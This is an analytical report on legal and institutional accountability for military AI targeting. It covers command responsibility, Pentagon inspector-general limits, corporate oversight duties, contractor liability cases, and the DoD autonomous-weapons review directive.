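A commander who orders a crime is directly guilty of it, while command responsibility covers commanders who fail to act. ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* traces the doctrine to the trials after the Second World War. To be liable, the superior must have had authority over the subordinate, known or had reason to know of the crime, been able to prevent it, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

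Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, codified the principles of command responsibility. Under *Article 86* (ICRC, 1977), superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was under way or coming, and did not take all feasible measures against it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent grave breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them to the competent authorities. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but the ICRC regards command responsibility as customary law that applies in both civil and international wars.

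Ignorance is a poor defence for a commander. According to the ICRC, a court cannot presume that a superior knew, but it can establish knowledge from circumstantial evidence, and a superior who fails to keep informed can also be liable. Liability is still not strict, because the law requires only steps within the superior's power.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets different tests for military commanders and civilian superiors. A commander is responsible if they knew or, in the circumstances, "should have known" that forces under their control were committing or about to commit crimes. A civilian superior must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes (quoted in CJAD's legal database, *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*), and the crimes must concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control. The textbook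 *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* describes the civilian test as the higher standard, so a minister is harder to convict than a general who had the same information. But a civilian who effectively acts as a military commander falls under the military test, which might include a defence secretary who personally directs operations.

Under either test, the superior must have effective control, meaning a real ability to prevent and punish the crimes, regardless of formal position. The chief executive of an AI developer has no such control over soldiers who use its model, so command responsibility would rarely apply to the developer.

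The ICC's prosecution of Jean-Pierre Bemba shows how hard the doctrine is to apply. Bemba, a Congolese politician, led a militia whose fighters murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The trial judges convicted him in 2016, partly because they found the inquiries he had ordered grossly inadequate. In 2018 the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two, finding that the trial judges had not properly weighed the difficulties of a commander whose troops were in another country. A commander who has ordered even a limited inquiry is therefore better placed than one who has ordered none.

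The doctrine is also hard to apply to AI because it requires a human subordinate who committed a crime. If software puts a school on a target list and an officer approves the strike in the honest belief that the building is a barracks, the officer has probably not committed a war crime, in which case the commander is not liable under the doctrine. Article 86 also allows lesser penalties, because it covers "penal or disciplinary responsibility" for any breach of the Protocol, and failing to take feasible precautions is a breach. States that follow the Protocol could therefore discipline a commander who tolerated careless verification, even if no prosecutor could bring a case.

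### Who opens an investigation

A commander usually starts a military investigation. In the US Army, the commander appoints an investigating officer to collect evidence and report back, and can then accept, change or reject the findings. The investigating officer should normally outrank the people under investigation. This works reasonably well when a general wants to know what a captain did. But if the captain was following a procedure the general approved, the general chooses who investigates his own decision, unless a higher headquarters takes over.

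The Pentagon's inspector general is supposed to be further removed from the chain of command. The law bars serving members of the armed forces from the post, and the inspector general can start audits and investigations on their own initiative. Anyone in the department, including service members, can file a complaint, and the law forbids reprisals for doing so. The general law on inspectors general, Chapter 4 of Title 5 of the US Code, forbids the heads of most federal agencies from preventing an investigation or a subpoena.

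The Pentagon has an exception to that rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, the inspector general is under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" in any audit or investigation that requires access to information about:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence matters
- counterintelligence matters
- other Pentagon units' criminal investigations related to national security
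- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

In these areas the secretary can stop the inspector general from starting or finishing an investigation, seeing the information or issuing a subpoena. The secretary must first determine that this is necessary to preserve national security interests. The inspector general then has 30 days to inform several committees of Congress, and the secretary has another 30 days to give them reasons, so the committees may not receive the reasons until 60 days after the secretary's decision. The statute does not require either statement to be public, and it does not give the committees power to reverse the decision.

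An investigation of AI targeting would almost certainly fall under this exception, because the target lists draw on intelligence and the strikes are part of an operational plan. The secretary could therefore stop the investigations that matter most here, but would have to explain the decision to members of Congress who control the Pentagon's budget. That is a deterrent if those members care about the issue.

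The U.S. Code also allows the inspector general to subpoena witnesses, though the office must use other procedures for federal employees. A federal court can enforce the subpoenas. The office could compel an engineer at Palantir or an AI developer to testify about a targeting system, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. Few other reviewers could question both the officers who used a model and the people who built it. The secretary can block these subpoenas too if they require access to the protected information.

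Inspectors general also have weak job security. The president can remove one, but has to give Congress written reasons 30 days beforehand. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others without that notice. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals had broken the law, but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

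### The directors' duty of oversight

Delaware's courts have developed company leaders' duty of oversight case by case. *Caremark* (1996) concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The judge, Chancellor William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system that brings them the information they need, but that only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable. He called such a claim possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

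Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had not reported suspicious transactions. The court held that directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, liability requires that the directors knew they were not doing their job, which amounts to bad faith. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a compliance programme and the board received reports from it, even though the programme had failed to catch the problem.

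For years afterwards judges dismissed most of these suits early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave shareholders more hope. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. In 2015 three people died after eating its products contaminated with listeria. Managers had received positive listeria tests, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular procedure for receiving reports on it. The court allowed the suit to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to the business, and it rejected the defence that the company had complied with federal food regulations.

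In 2021 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. The suit survived a motion to dismiss, and the directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle it. Shareholders in such cases sue on the company's behalf, so the money went to Boeing, and victims' families had to bring their own claims.

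*McDonald's* (2023) extended the directors' duty to officers. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring warnings about sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. The court held that officers must watch for warning signs in their own area and report serious ones upwards. Like directors, they breach this duty only if they act in bad faith. The court later dismissed the claims against the company's directors, who had responded once they learned of the problems.

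Model safety could plausibly be as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. It is less clear that a breach of the developer's usage policy would be treated as seriously. The oversight cases mostly concern companies that broke the law or endangered their customers. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery refused to treat a failure to foresee business risk like those failures. When a military customer breaks a usage policy, the developer may not have broken any law, and its directors could argue that they were free to tolerate the breach for commercial reasons. Shareholders would have a stronger case if the breach exposed the company to lawsuits or if the board had told investors that it was enforcing the policy.

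Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This duty protects a board that gives up revenue for safety. But only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A family whose house a model wrongly ranked as a target has no claim under this law, even though the company's conduct plainly affects them. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee are additional checks that the companies chose to create.

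### What a leader wants to hear

The "should have known" and "bad faith" standards give military and corporate leaders different reasons to want a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer finds that officers approved 38 per cent of last month's targets in under ten seconds each, and that several of those targets were homes.

A commander who might be liable for crimes he should have known about has good reason to ask for the finding early, because a warning gives him time to stop the crimes. But once he has the report, he can no longer deny knowing what is in it. He will want detailed findings if he can fix the problem, but may prefer a vague or spoken report if he expects his superiors to refuse him more staff.

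Directors in Delaware mainly need proof that they made an honest effort. They are safest if the company has a reporting system and the minutes show that the board discussed its reports. A mediocre review may protect them nearly as well as an excellent one, since AmSouth's directors won even though their reporting system had failed. A clear written warning is riskier for directors, because if they do nothing about it, they may later have to explain why. Shareholders with a proper reason can demand board minutes before they sue, so a director has grounds to want the 38 per cent figure kept out of the minutes unless the board intends to act.

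The test for civilian superiors in Article 28 resembles the Delaware rule more than the military one, since both hold leaders liable for disregarding clear warnings. But the ICC can imprison a superior, while a director in an oversight case normally faces at most a damages award, which insurance often covers.

A review body can make vague reporting harder by writing down its findings, dating them and sending them to more than one person. Leaders take a greater risk in ignoring a report if the commander's superior or an independent director also receives it. The "should have known" test suits this work better than bad faith because it also covers leaders who avoid asking. For military AI, however, the test applies only after someone has committed a crime. Armed forces would have to write the same standard into their disciplinary rules for it to cover careless checking.

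### The contractor between them

Contractors work alongside the military without fully belonging to its chain of command. The best-known test of their liability concerns Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq where soldiers and the contractor CACI's interrogators abused detainees beginning in late 2003. An Army investigation in 2004 found that CACI employees took part in the torture and encouraged it, according to Common Dreams' *'Correct This Injustice'*. CACI denies wrongdoing.

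Three Iraqi men pursued *Al Shimari v. CACI*, a suit filed in 2008. As Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* recounts, the courts narrowed the original 20 claims to conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. The first jury could not agree. In November 2024, a second jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages.

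The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, upheld the verdict 2–1 in March 2026. CACI claimed to share the government's immunity, but it had never argued that the government authorised the specific acts. It also argued that courts should not second-guess military decisions. The majority replied that judges can assess whether military conduct was lawful, even if they may be unable to assess whether it was reasonable. The court also allowed the reports of the Abu Ghraib investigations as evidence, so a reviewer's findings could help outsiders win a case years later. CACI had tried to make the United States reimburse it for any damages, but failed because the government was immune.

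That ruling no longer stands. The plaintiffs had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in American courts. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Cisco v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under the statute for violations of international norms. It left open claims that correspond to three eighteenth-century offences, including piracy. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs then compared CACI to pirates, as the Fourth Circuit had done in March. On 28 August that court rejected the comparison, reversed the verdict and ordered the case dismissed.

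The court reversed the verdict on statutory grounds and did not find that the jury had got the facts wrong. On 30 November the three men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), a press release from their lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights. They argue that their case meets the conditions that *Cisco* left in place. Their chances look poor, because they are asking the Court to read a five-month-old decision more generously than the Fourth Circuit did. For now, nobody can cite the CACI verdict as proof that an AI supplier risks having to pay foreign victims of a military operation.

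Contractors still face claims under state law, however, and another 2026 decision strengthened such claims. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked under the contractor Fluor at the US base at Bagram in Afghanistan, blew himself up there, killing five people and wounding 17. He had built the bomb inside the base with tools he did not need for his job. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered brain injuries while stopping him, sued Fluor for negligence. The lower courts dismissed the suit because it arose from combat activities in wartime. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed, holding that federal law does not block such a suit where the government neither ordered nor authorised what the contractor did.

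The decision gives contractors a reason to find out whether their staff follow military instructions. Fluor was supposed to keep Nayeb in constant view outside his work site, but the Army found that Fluor's supervisors poorly understood who was responsible for him. An internal reviewer could have discovered this quickly by asking the supervisors.

For companies that supply equipment, the Court restated an older defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It protects a supplier if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about the equipment's dangers. It would generally not protect the maker of a stock product. An AI developer that sells the military its ordinary commercial model might therefore have less protection than one that builds a model to detailed military specifications. A developer that hides bad test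 results could also lose the defence. The law thus encourages a developer to test its model and report the failures, but deals much less with monitoring how the military later uses it.

It is unclear whether foreign civilians could use this route. Hencely was an American soldier suing under South Carolina law. An Iranian family suing over an air strike would face arguments about which state's law applied and whether the military, rather than the developer, made the decision that killed their relatives. If officers chose the target and the model worked as the Pentagon specified, the developer would have a strong defence.

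### One skipped check in both systems

In a hypothetical case, a general's standing order requires a targeting cell to open a recent image of every site before approving a strike. During a busy week, the colonel in charge tells the officers to skip this step whenever the AI model gives a high confidence score. A captain objects, and the colonel tells her to carry on. Over ten days, the cell approves 400 targets without looking at an image. One is a depot that became a clinic two months earlier, and the strike on it kills thirty people.

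The developer's contract requires a person to evaluate each target. On the eighth day, one of the developer's engineers, who has a security clearance and works at the headquarters, notices that approvals are taking four seconds. She emails the executive in charge of government business, who files the email and does nothing.

The captain could point out that the colonel's instruction contradicts the general's order. But the instruction is not manifestly criminal, so if she refuses, her career depends on a court-martial agreeing with her. The engineer can complain without risking prison, but she cannot make the officers open the images. Her company may also be wary of questioning the military about it, because the Pentagon cited such a question when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

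After the strike, the general would probably appoint someone to investigate the cell. If the general had pressed the colonel for more targets, a higher commander should appoint the investigator instead. The inspector general could also investigate, unless the secretary stopped the work. At the developer, the chief executive could ask the company's lawyers to investigate, or the directors could hire an outside firm. Neither the lawyers nor the firm would have a right to see the strike file.

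| Person | What the person did | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | Objected, then obeyed | Little or none |
| Colonel | Told officers to break a standing order | Loss of post, possible court-martial |
| General | Saw approvals double and did not ask why | Reprimand or loss of command |
| Developer's executive | Ignored the engineer's warning | Possible dismissal; a shareholder suit only with proof of bad faith and harm to the company |
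| Developer's directors | Never asked how the military used the model | A shareholder suit, if they had made no good-faith effort to oversee a central risk |

Nobody in the table is clearly guilty of a war crime, because the officers believed the clinic was a depot. If an analyst had told the officers it was a clinic treating civilians and they had approved the strike anyway, they might be criminals, and prosecutors could ask whether the general knew or should have known what they were doing. The directors' position would hardly change, because the officers do not work for them.

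### Does a chain of command make compliance easier?

One advantage of a chain of command is that a general can make thousands of people follow a rule about AI faster than any supplier could. When the general learns about the skipped images, he can restore the check that evening, and officers who ignore him commit an offence. The developer can write a letter, renegotiate or refuse to renew the contract, all of which take weeks. Soldiers are also used to written procedures and inspections.

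An officer can use the same authority to suspend a rule just as quickly. The colonel suspended the check with one sentence, over the captain's objection. Written orders can also be ignored, as at Bagram, where Fluor's staff ignored the base's detailed escort policy.

Obedience helps even less in finding violations. An investigating officer who depends on the general for promotion has reason to blame the colonel and leave the general's demand for more targets out of the report. The institution's interests can also bias an investigation. The Army's report on Bagram mainly blamed Fluor, and the evidence against Fluor was strong. But according to the U.S. Supreme Court, the military had approved Nayeb's employment despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. An investigator from outside the Army might have divided the blame differently.

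Companies have the same problem lower down, where compliance staff usually report to the managers they check. They have one advantage at the top, because a board with independent directors formally outranks the chief executive and can dismiss him. A general's superiors can dismiss him too, but they usually want results from the same campaign. The company's advantage depends on the directors' willingness to use their power, and Delaware law requires very little of them.

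A military makes it easier to enforce a rule that its leaders already want to keep, but harder for a subordinate to show that those leaders are breaking it. Congress has addressed the same weakness in military criminal justice. Since December 2023, special prosecutors outside the ordinary chain of command, instead of commanders, have decided whether to prosecute murder, sexual assault and several other serious offences. They report to the civilian secretary of their service. Their authority does not cover a targeting cell that skips its checks, but Congress could make a reviewer of AI targeting equally independent of the commanders under review.

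## Legal and senior review before a weapon is fielded

Reviewers who examine a weapon before it is used don't have to blame anyone for misusing it, whereas someone investigating a strike may have to blame the people who control the records. The reviewers instead face pressure from officials who have already spent money on the weapon and want it in the field.

### The legal question under Article 36

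When a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon fails the review if a treaty bans it outright (as with blinding lasers), if it causes unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can direct it at a military target. A guided missile passes even though a crew could fire it at a hospital, because the review concerns the weapon's normal and expected use.

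The Protocol lets each state decide who carries out the review and does not require anyone to publish the result. More than 170 states have joined it, but only a small minority have publicly described a standing procedure. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rest review weapons in secret, rely on the seller's assurances or do nothing.

Sweden has one of the oldest permanent review bodies. In 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol, its government set up a delegation to review weapons projects. The delegation includes lawyers and military, medical and technical experts. If it finds a legal problem, it can call for design changes or for limits on how Swedish forces use the weapon. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it has also reviewed weapons since 1974 under its own policy. The lawyers who conduct these US reviews usually belong to the service that wants the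 weapon.

A mixed board is better suited to reviewing AI weapons than a lawyer working alone. Before a lawyer can judge whether a recognition model tells a lorry from a missile launcher well enough to be lawful, somebody has to read the test results and decide whether the tests were realistic. But even a mixed board depends on the evidence the weapon's sponsor gives it.

### Which weapons need senior approval

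The Pentagon requires senior review of some autonomous weapons in addition to the legal review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out the procedure. It is the latest public version of Directive 3000.09, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026.

Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not.

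The definition does not mention AI, and a weapon can meet it with conventional software. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (Gregory Allen, 2022) gives the example of Israel's Harpy, a decades-old drone that can circle for up to nine hours until it detects a radar signal that matches one in its library, and then attack the source.

The directive leaves out cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles altogether. It also covers only the Pentagon, so, as Human Rights Watch points out, it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. Among the weapons that it does cover, four kinds need no senior review:

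- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

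The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, falls under the exemption for crewed ships. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when too many missiles approach at once.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* quotes Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University as saying that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work". A robot carrying supplies through enemy territory could have an autonomous cannon for self-defence and use it on a tank formation without any senior official having approved the weapon. The tanks would count as equipment, even with people inside. The wording supports his concern, because weapons that defend crewed ships are exempt only for "time-critical or saturation attacks", while the exemption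 for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit.

The 2023 text also allows an exempt weapon to be located away from the base it defends, with its supervisor connected over a network. Breaking Defense concludes that such a weapon could still fire unsupervised if the network failed. The directive does not clearly rule this out. It defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene, but the definition does not specify what should happen when the connection is lost. The previous version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was stricter about semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which it barred from selecting new targets by themselves if communications failed.

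Human Rights Watch complains that it is unclear who decides whether a weapon is exempt. The 2023 directive requires the under secretary for acquisition to ensure that officials document each exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. A standing review body could use those documents to compare the use that a programme office claimed for a weapon with what forces later did with it.

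### The two approvals

Three officials must approve a weapon that is not exempt before formal development begins, and again before fielding. Formal development begins roughly when a programme has a preliminary design and starts engineering a product. Research, experiments and prototypes come earlier and need no senior approval. But the directive defines fielding as any operational use, however the military acquired the weapon, so a unit that takes an experimental drone into combat has fielded it.

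| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | A design that allows appropriate levels of it | A demonstration with the real controls, training and procedures |
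| Testing | A plan for realistic tests | An assessment under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | A design that keeps to a set time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | Working safety and cyber protections, and a system for monitoring changes in use |
| Correction | No separate check | Proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

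The table leaves out a few items. The full list has seven checks at each stage, 14 in all, up from 11 in the 2012 version. The additions are a check before development that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and a check at both stages that any AI is consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles.

The evidence is much stronger at the second stage, when reviewers have test results rather than plans, but the standard for approval is vague at both. Officials must satisfy themselves that tests meet a "sufficient standard" given the possible consequences of an error, and the directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". The directive gives no numbers, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A reviewer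 would need to see those thresholds to know whether a weapon had met the standard.

Human Rights Watch also worries that the 2023 text redefined "unintended engagement" to cover force against the wrong target but not unintended harm to nearby civilians. This concern seems overstated because the full definition includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", a phrase missing from the part Human Rights Watch quotes.

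### The waiver and the working group

Any of the four officials who take part in the approvals can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in "cases of urgent military need". The one-sentence waiver clause does not define urgency, set an expiry date or require anyone to review the weapon later.

The 2012 version excluded the legal review from the waiver, and the 2023 clause drops that exclusion. Another paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews. A weapon with a waiver therefore still needs a legal review, but no senior official has to confirm before fielding that the review took place.

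The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the Pentagon created in 2023, is the part of this procedure that most resembles a standing review body. Its members represent the under secretaries, the general counsel, the testing director, the chief AI officer and the Joint Staff. It prepares cases for the officials who approve weapons. If a service asks, the group also advises whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems the review might raise.

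Like Sweden's delegation, the group includes lawyers, testers and engineers. But every member is a government employee or a serving officer, and the offices they represent include those that develop and buy weapons. The group cannot reject anything, and unless a service asks, it does not advise on whether a weapon is exempt. The directive gives it no role once a weapon is in the field.

### A strict gate or a clear route

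In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" under the directive, which was then more than six years old. The Congressional Research Service reported in the same year that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. According to Breaking Defense, the spokesperson's statement could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. Officials may also have placed some programmes under an exemption without much scrutiny, in which case those weapons would not have been "required" to undergo review either.

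Pentagon officials have since become less forthcoming. In January 2023, one official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials gave the same answer to repeated questions that year. In August 2023, an unnamed Pentagon expert said, "We have started that process," but added that the details were classified. No named case appears to have become public since. A law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on its approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, so some legislators may know more.

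Allen called the review "incredibly rigorous" and thought the best proof was that no Pentagon organisation had even tried to pass it. He also showed that some officers misunderstood the rule. In 2021 the Army colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise every engagement. The directive had never required this, and it expressly exempted some of the defences the colonel was working on.

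Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, disagrees about how hard the review is. His *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) describes it as a "simple checklist" of requirements that any weapon should already meet, and says that myths about the policy deter developers. Klare told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision gives programme managers a "green light", because they now know which requirements they have to meet. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, said that it required a review without explaining how to get one. Campaigners read the revision in much the same way, but dislike it for that reason. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it "not a policy of self-restraint".

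The lack of cases before 2019 fits both views, because developers may have avoided a demanding review or may have had no weapon that needed one. Horowitz has the better argument based on the text alone, since most of the 14 checks repeat what the Pentagon requires of every weapon, and the directive bans nothing. But even an easy checklist can strongly deter developers if three of the Pentagon's busiest officials have to approve the weapon twice. A developer can avoid the delay by having a person select each target, which many critics of autonomous weapons would probably welcome.

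To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how many weapons the services submitted for review, how many the officials rejected or sent back, and how many received waivers. The Pentagon could publish those totals without naming any weapon.

### One software update

A modified version of an approved weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the original's, enough to put it outside the scope of the earlier approval.

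Horowitz imagines a future combat drone that a commander authorises to attack enemy bombers. Suppose the three officials approved version 1 of this drone to attack two types of bomber over open ocean. The enemy then fits its bombers with devices that change their heat signature, and the drone starts to fail to recognise them. The developer retrains the recognition model on new images to produce version 2. In tests against 1,000 simulated bombers with the new devices, version 1 recognises 820 and version 2 recognises 960. In 10,000 simulated encounters with other aircraft, version 1 wrongly selects two as targets and version 2 selects nine. The numbers are invented.

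| What the directive compares | What changed | Substantially different? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Same design, retrained on new images | Arguable |
| Missions | Nothing | No |
| Operating environments | Nothing | No |
| Targets | Nothing on paper | No |
| Enemy countermeasures | The new devices | Probably |

The developer made the update to deal with a new countermeasure, so that item has almost certainly changed. The earlier approval still covers version 2 if the officials worded it to include "infrared countermeasures" in general. If they listed only the devices known at the time, version 2 needs both approvals again.

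No part of this test is designed to measure errors directly, but version 2 makes more than four times as many wrong selections. Some of the difference may be due to chance. If both versions were equally likely to make errors, version 2 would make nine or more of the 11 errors about 3 per cent of the time. Testers would want many more runs before deciding, but a programme office that looked only at the improved recognition of bombers might never ask for them.

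Version 2 needs testing even if the programme office decides that the old approval covers it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a system must go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. Since September 2026, a person has also had to approve any change that an AI tool writes to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Neither rule requires the three officials to review version 2.

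Sending the reviewers every update would be impractical. A developer that retrained the model every two weeks would produce 26 versions a year and need 52 approvals, two for each version. The directive also calls for weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly, which would be difficult if each change needed a slow review.

Before the 2023 revision, Allen sensibly proposed that the officials approve the developer's process for retraining and testing the model, and specify in advance which changes require a new review. The revision listed the kinds of change that matter but did not adopt the rest of his proposal. The officials can still write such conditions into an individual approval. For the drone, they could set a rule that reviewers can check, such as requiring a new review if wrong selections exceed four in 10,000 over at least 100,000 simulated encounters.

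### Software that recommends targets

Much of the AI that the US military used in Iran would not have needed senior review. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and a platform such as Maven ranks targets for officers but does not fire on them. The Pentagon could treat such software as part of a weapon system, but this would change little because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It allows those weapons to perform functions such as "prioritizing selected targets", provided that an operator keeps control over the decision to select targets.

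The classification therefore depends on a human decision that the directive's procedure cannot verify. If officers spend four seconds on each target and approve every one the software recommends, the system behaves much like an autonomous weapon. It is still classified as semi-autonomous because a person selected each target, and no senior official has to examine whether the officers exercised any judgment.

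The Pentagon relies on the same distinction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting on the day of that report. The official's description may be accurate, but it also keeps such tools out of senior review.

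An Article 36 review could cover more, because the treaty applies to a "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons. A state could reasonably decide that a new way of choosing thousands of targets is a method of warfare. The United States would have to adopt that reading as a matter of policy.

### Lawful weapons used unlawfully

A weapon that has passed review can still be misused. The directive requires combatant commanders to use autonomous weapons in line with the law of war and with the weapon's design, testing and approval. They must get senior approval before using an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption. A commander could break these rules by leaving a ship's gun in automatic mode near a busy civilian air route. Because the gun itself would be unchanged since its review, only someone monitoring its use could discover the breach.

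Defensive systems can also do serious harm by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which are among the systems the exemption is meant for, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz argues that existing checks are enough for such weapons, and the Phalanx's long service supports him, but the Patriot cases make it harder to assume that defensive weapons are safe.

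The Pentagon is trying to speed up the remaining checks on some of these weapons. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces a Pentagon announcement of new rules for counter-drone systems. Under these rules, lawyers should generally finish a legal review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services will not repeat a safety review unless "a material change creates a new risk". An official who refuses a request must document the reasons and send them to a central task force. If the official does not decide within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

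Ten days may be enough to review a jammer that closely resembles one the lawyers have already approved, and it makes sense for the services to share finished reviews. The greater concern is that the announcement requires written reasons for a refusal but mentions no such requirement for an approval, which makes it easier for an unsure official to approve. Some terms may have changed since then, because Hegseth issued a corrected version on 10 November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

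### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In September 2026 Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a planning memo dated 30 November. The Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act.

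The deadlines and mission statement that Vincent reports do not mention senior review. The 2023 directive applies to the whole department, so the command would still need approval for any autonomous weapon that was not exempt. It would also have the same duties as other combatant commands over how its forces use such weapons.

The plan to give the command "service-like authorities" complicates this. If those include developing and buying weapons, the command would resemble US Special Operations Command, which equips its own forces. The directive lists the head of Special Operations Command among the officials who must submit weapons for senior review. The list dates from 2023, before anyone had proposed the new command, so the Pentagon would need to add its commander. That officer would be under pressure to field drones quickly and also be responsible for asking whether they need approval.

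## Permanent military and intelligence bodies that monitor systems in use

The Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons has no further role once a weapon is in the field, so someone else has to notice when forces use it in ways the reviewers never approved. A monitoring body can ask operators what they are doing, or it can have a legal right to their records. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council relies on voluntary cooperation, while the federal court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance can demand an explanation and withhold its approval until it gets one.

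### A council without a charter

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set out six tenets for it in a memo, including oversight across the department and real-time monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort". The Pentagon's central AI office writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. They share problems and methods through the council, and the AI office's small Responsible AI Division organises its meetings.

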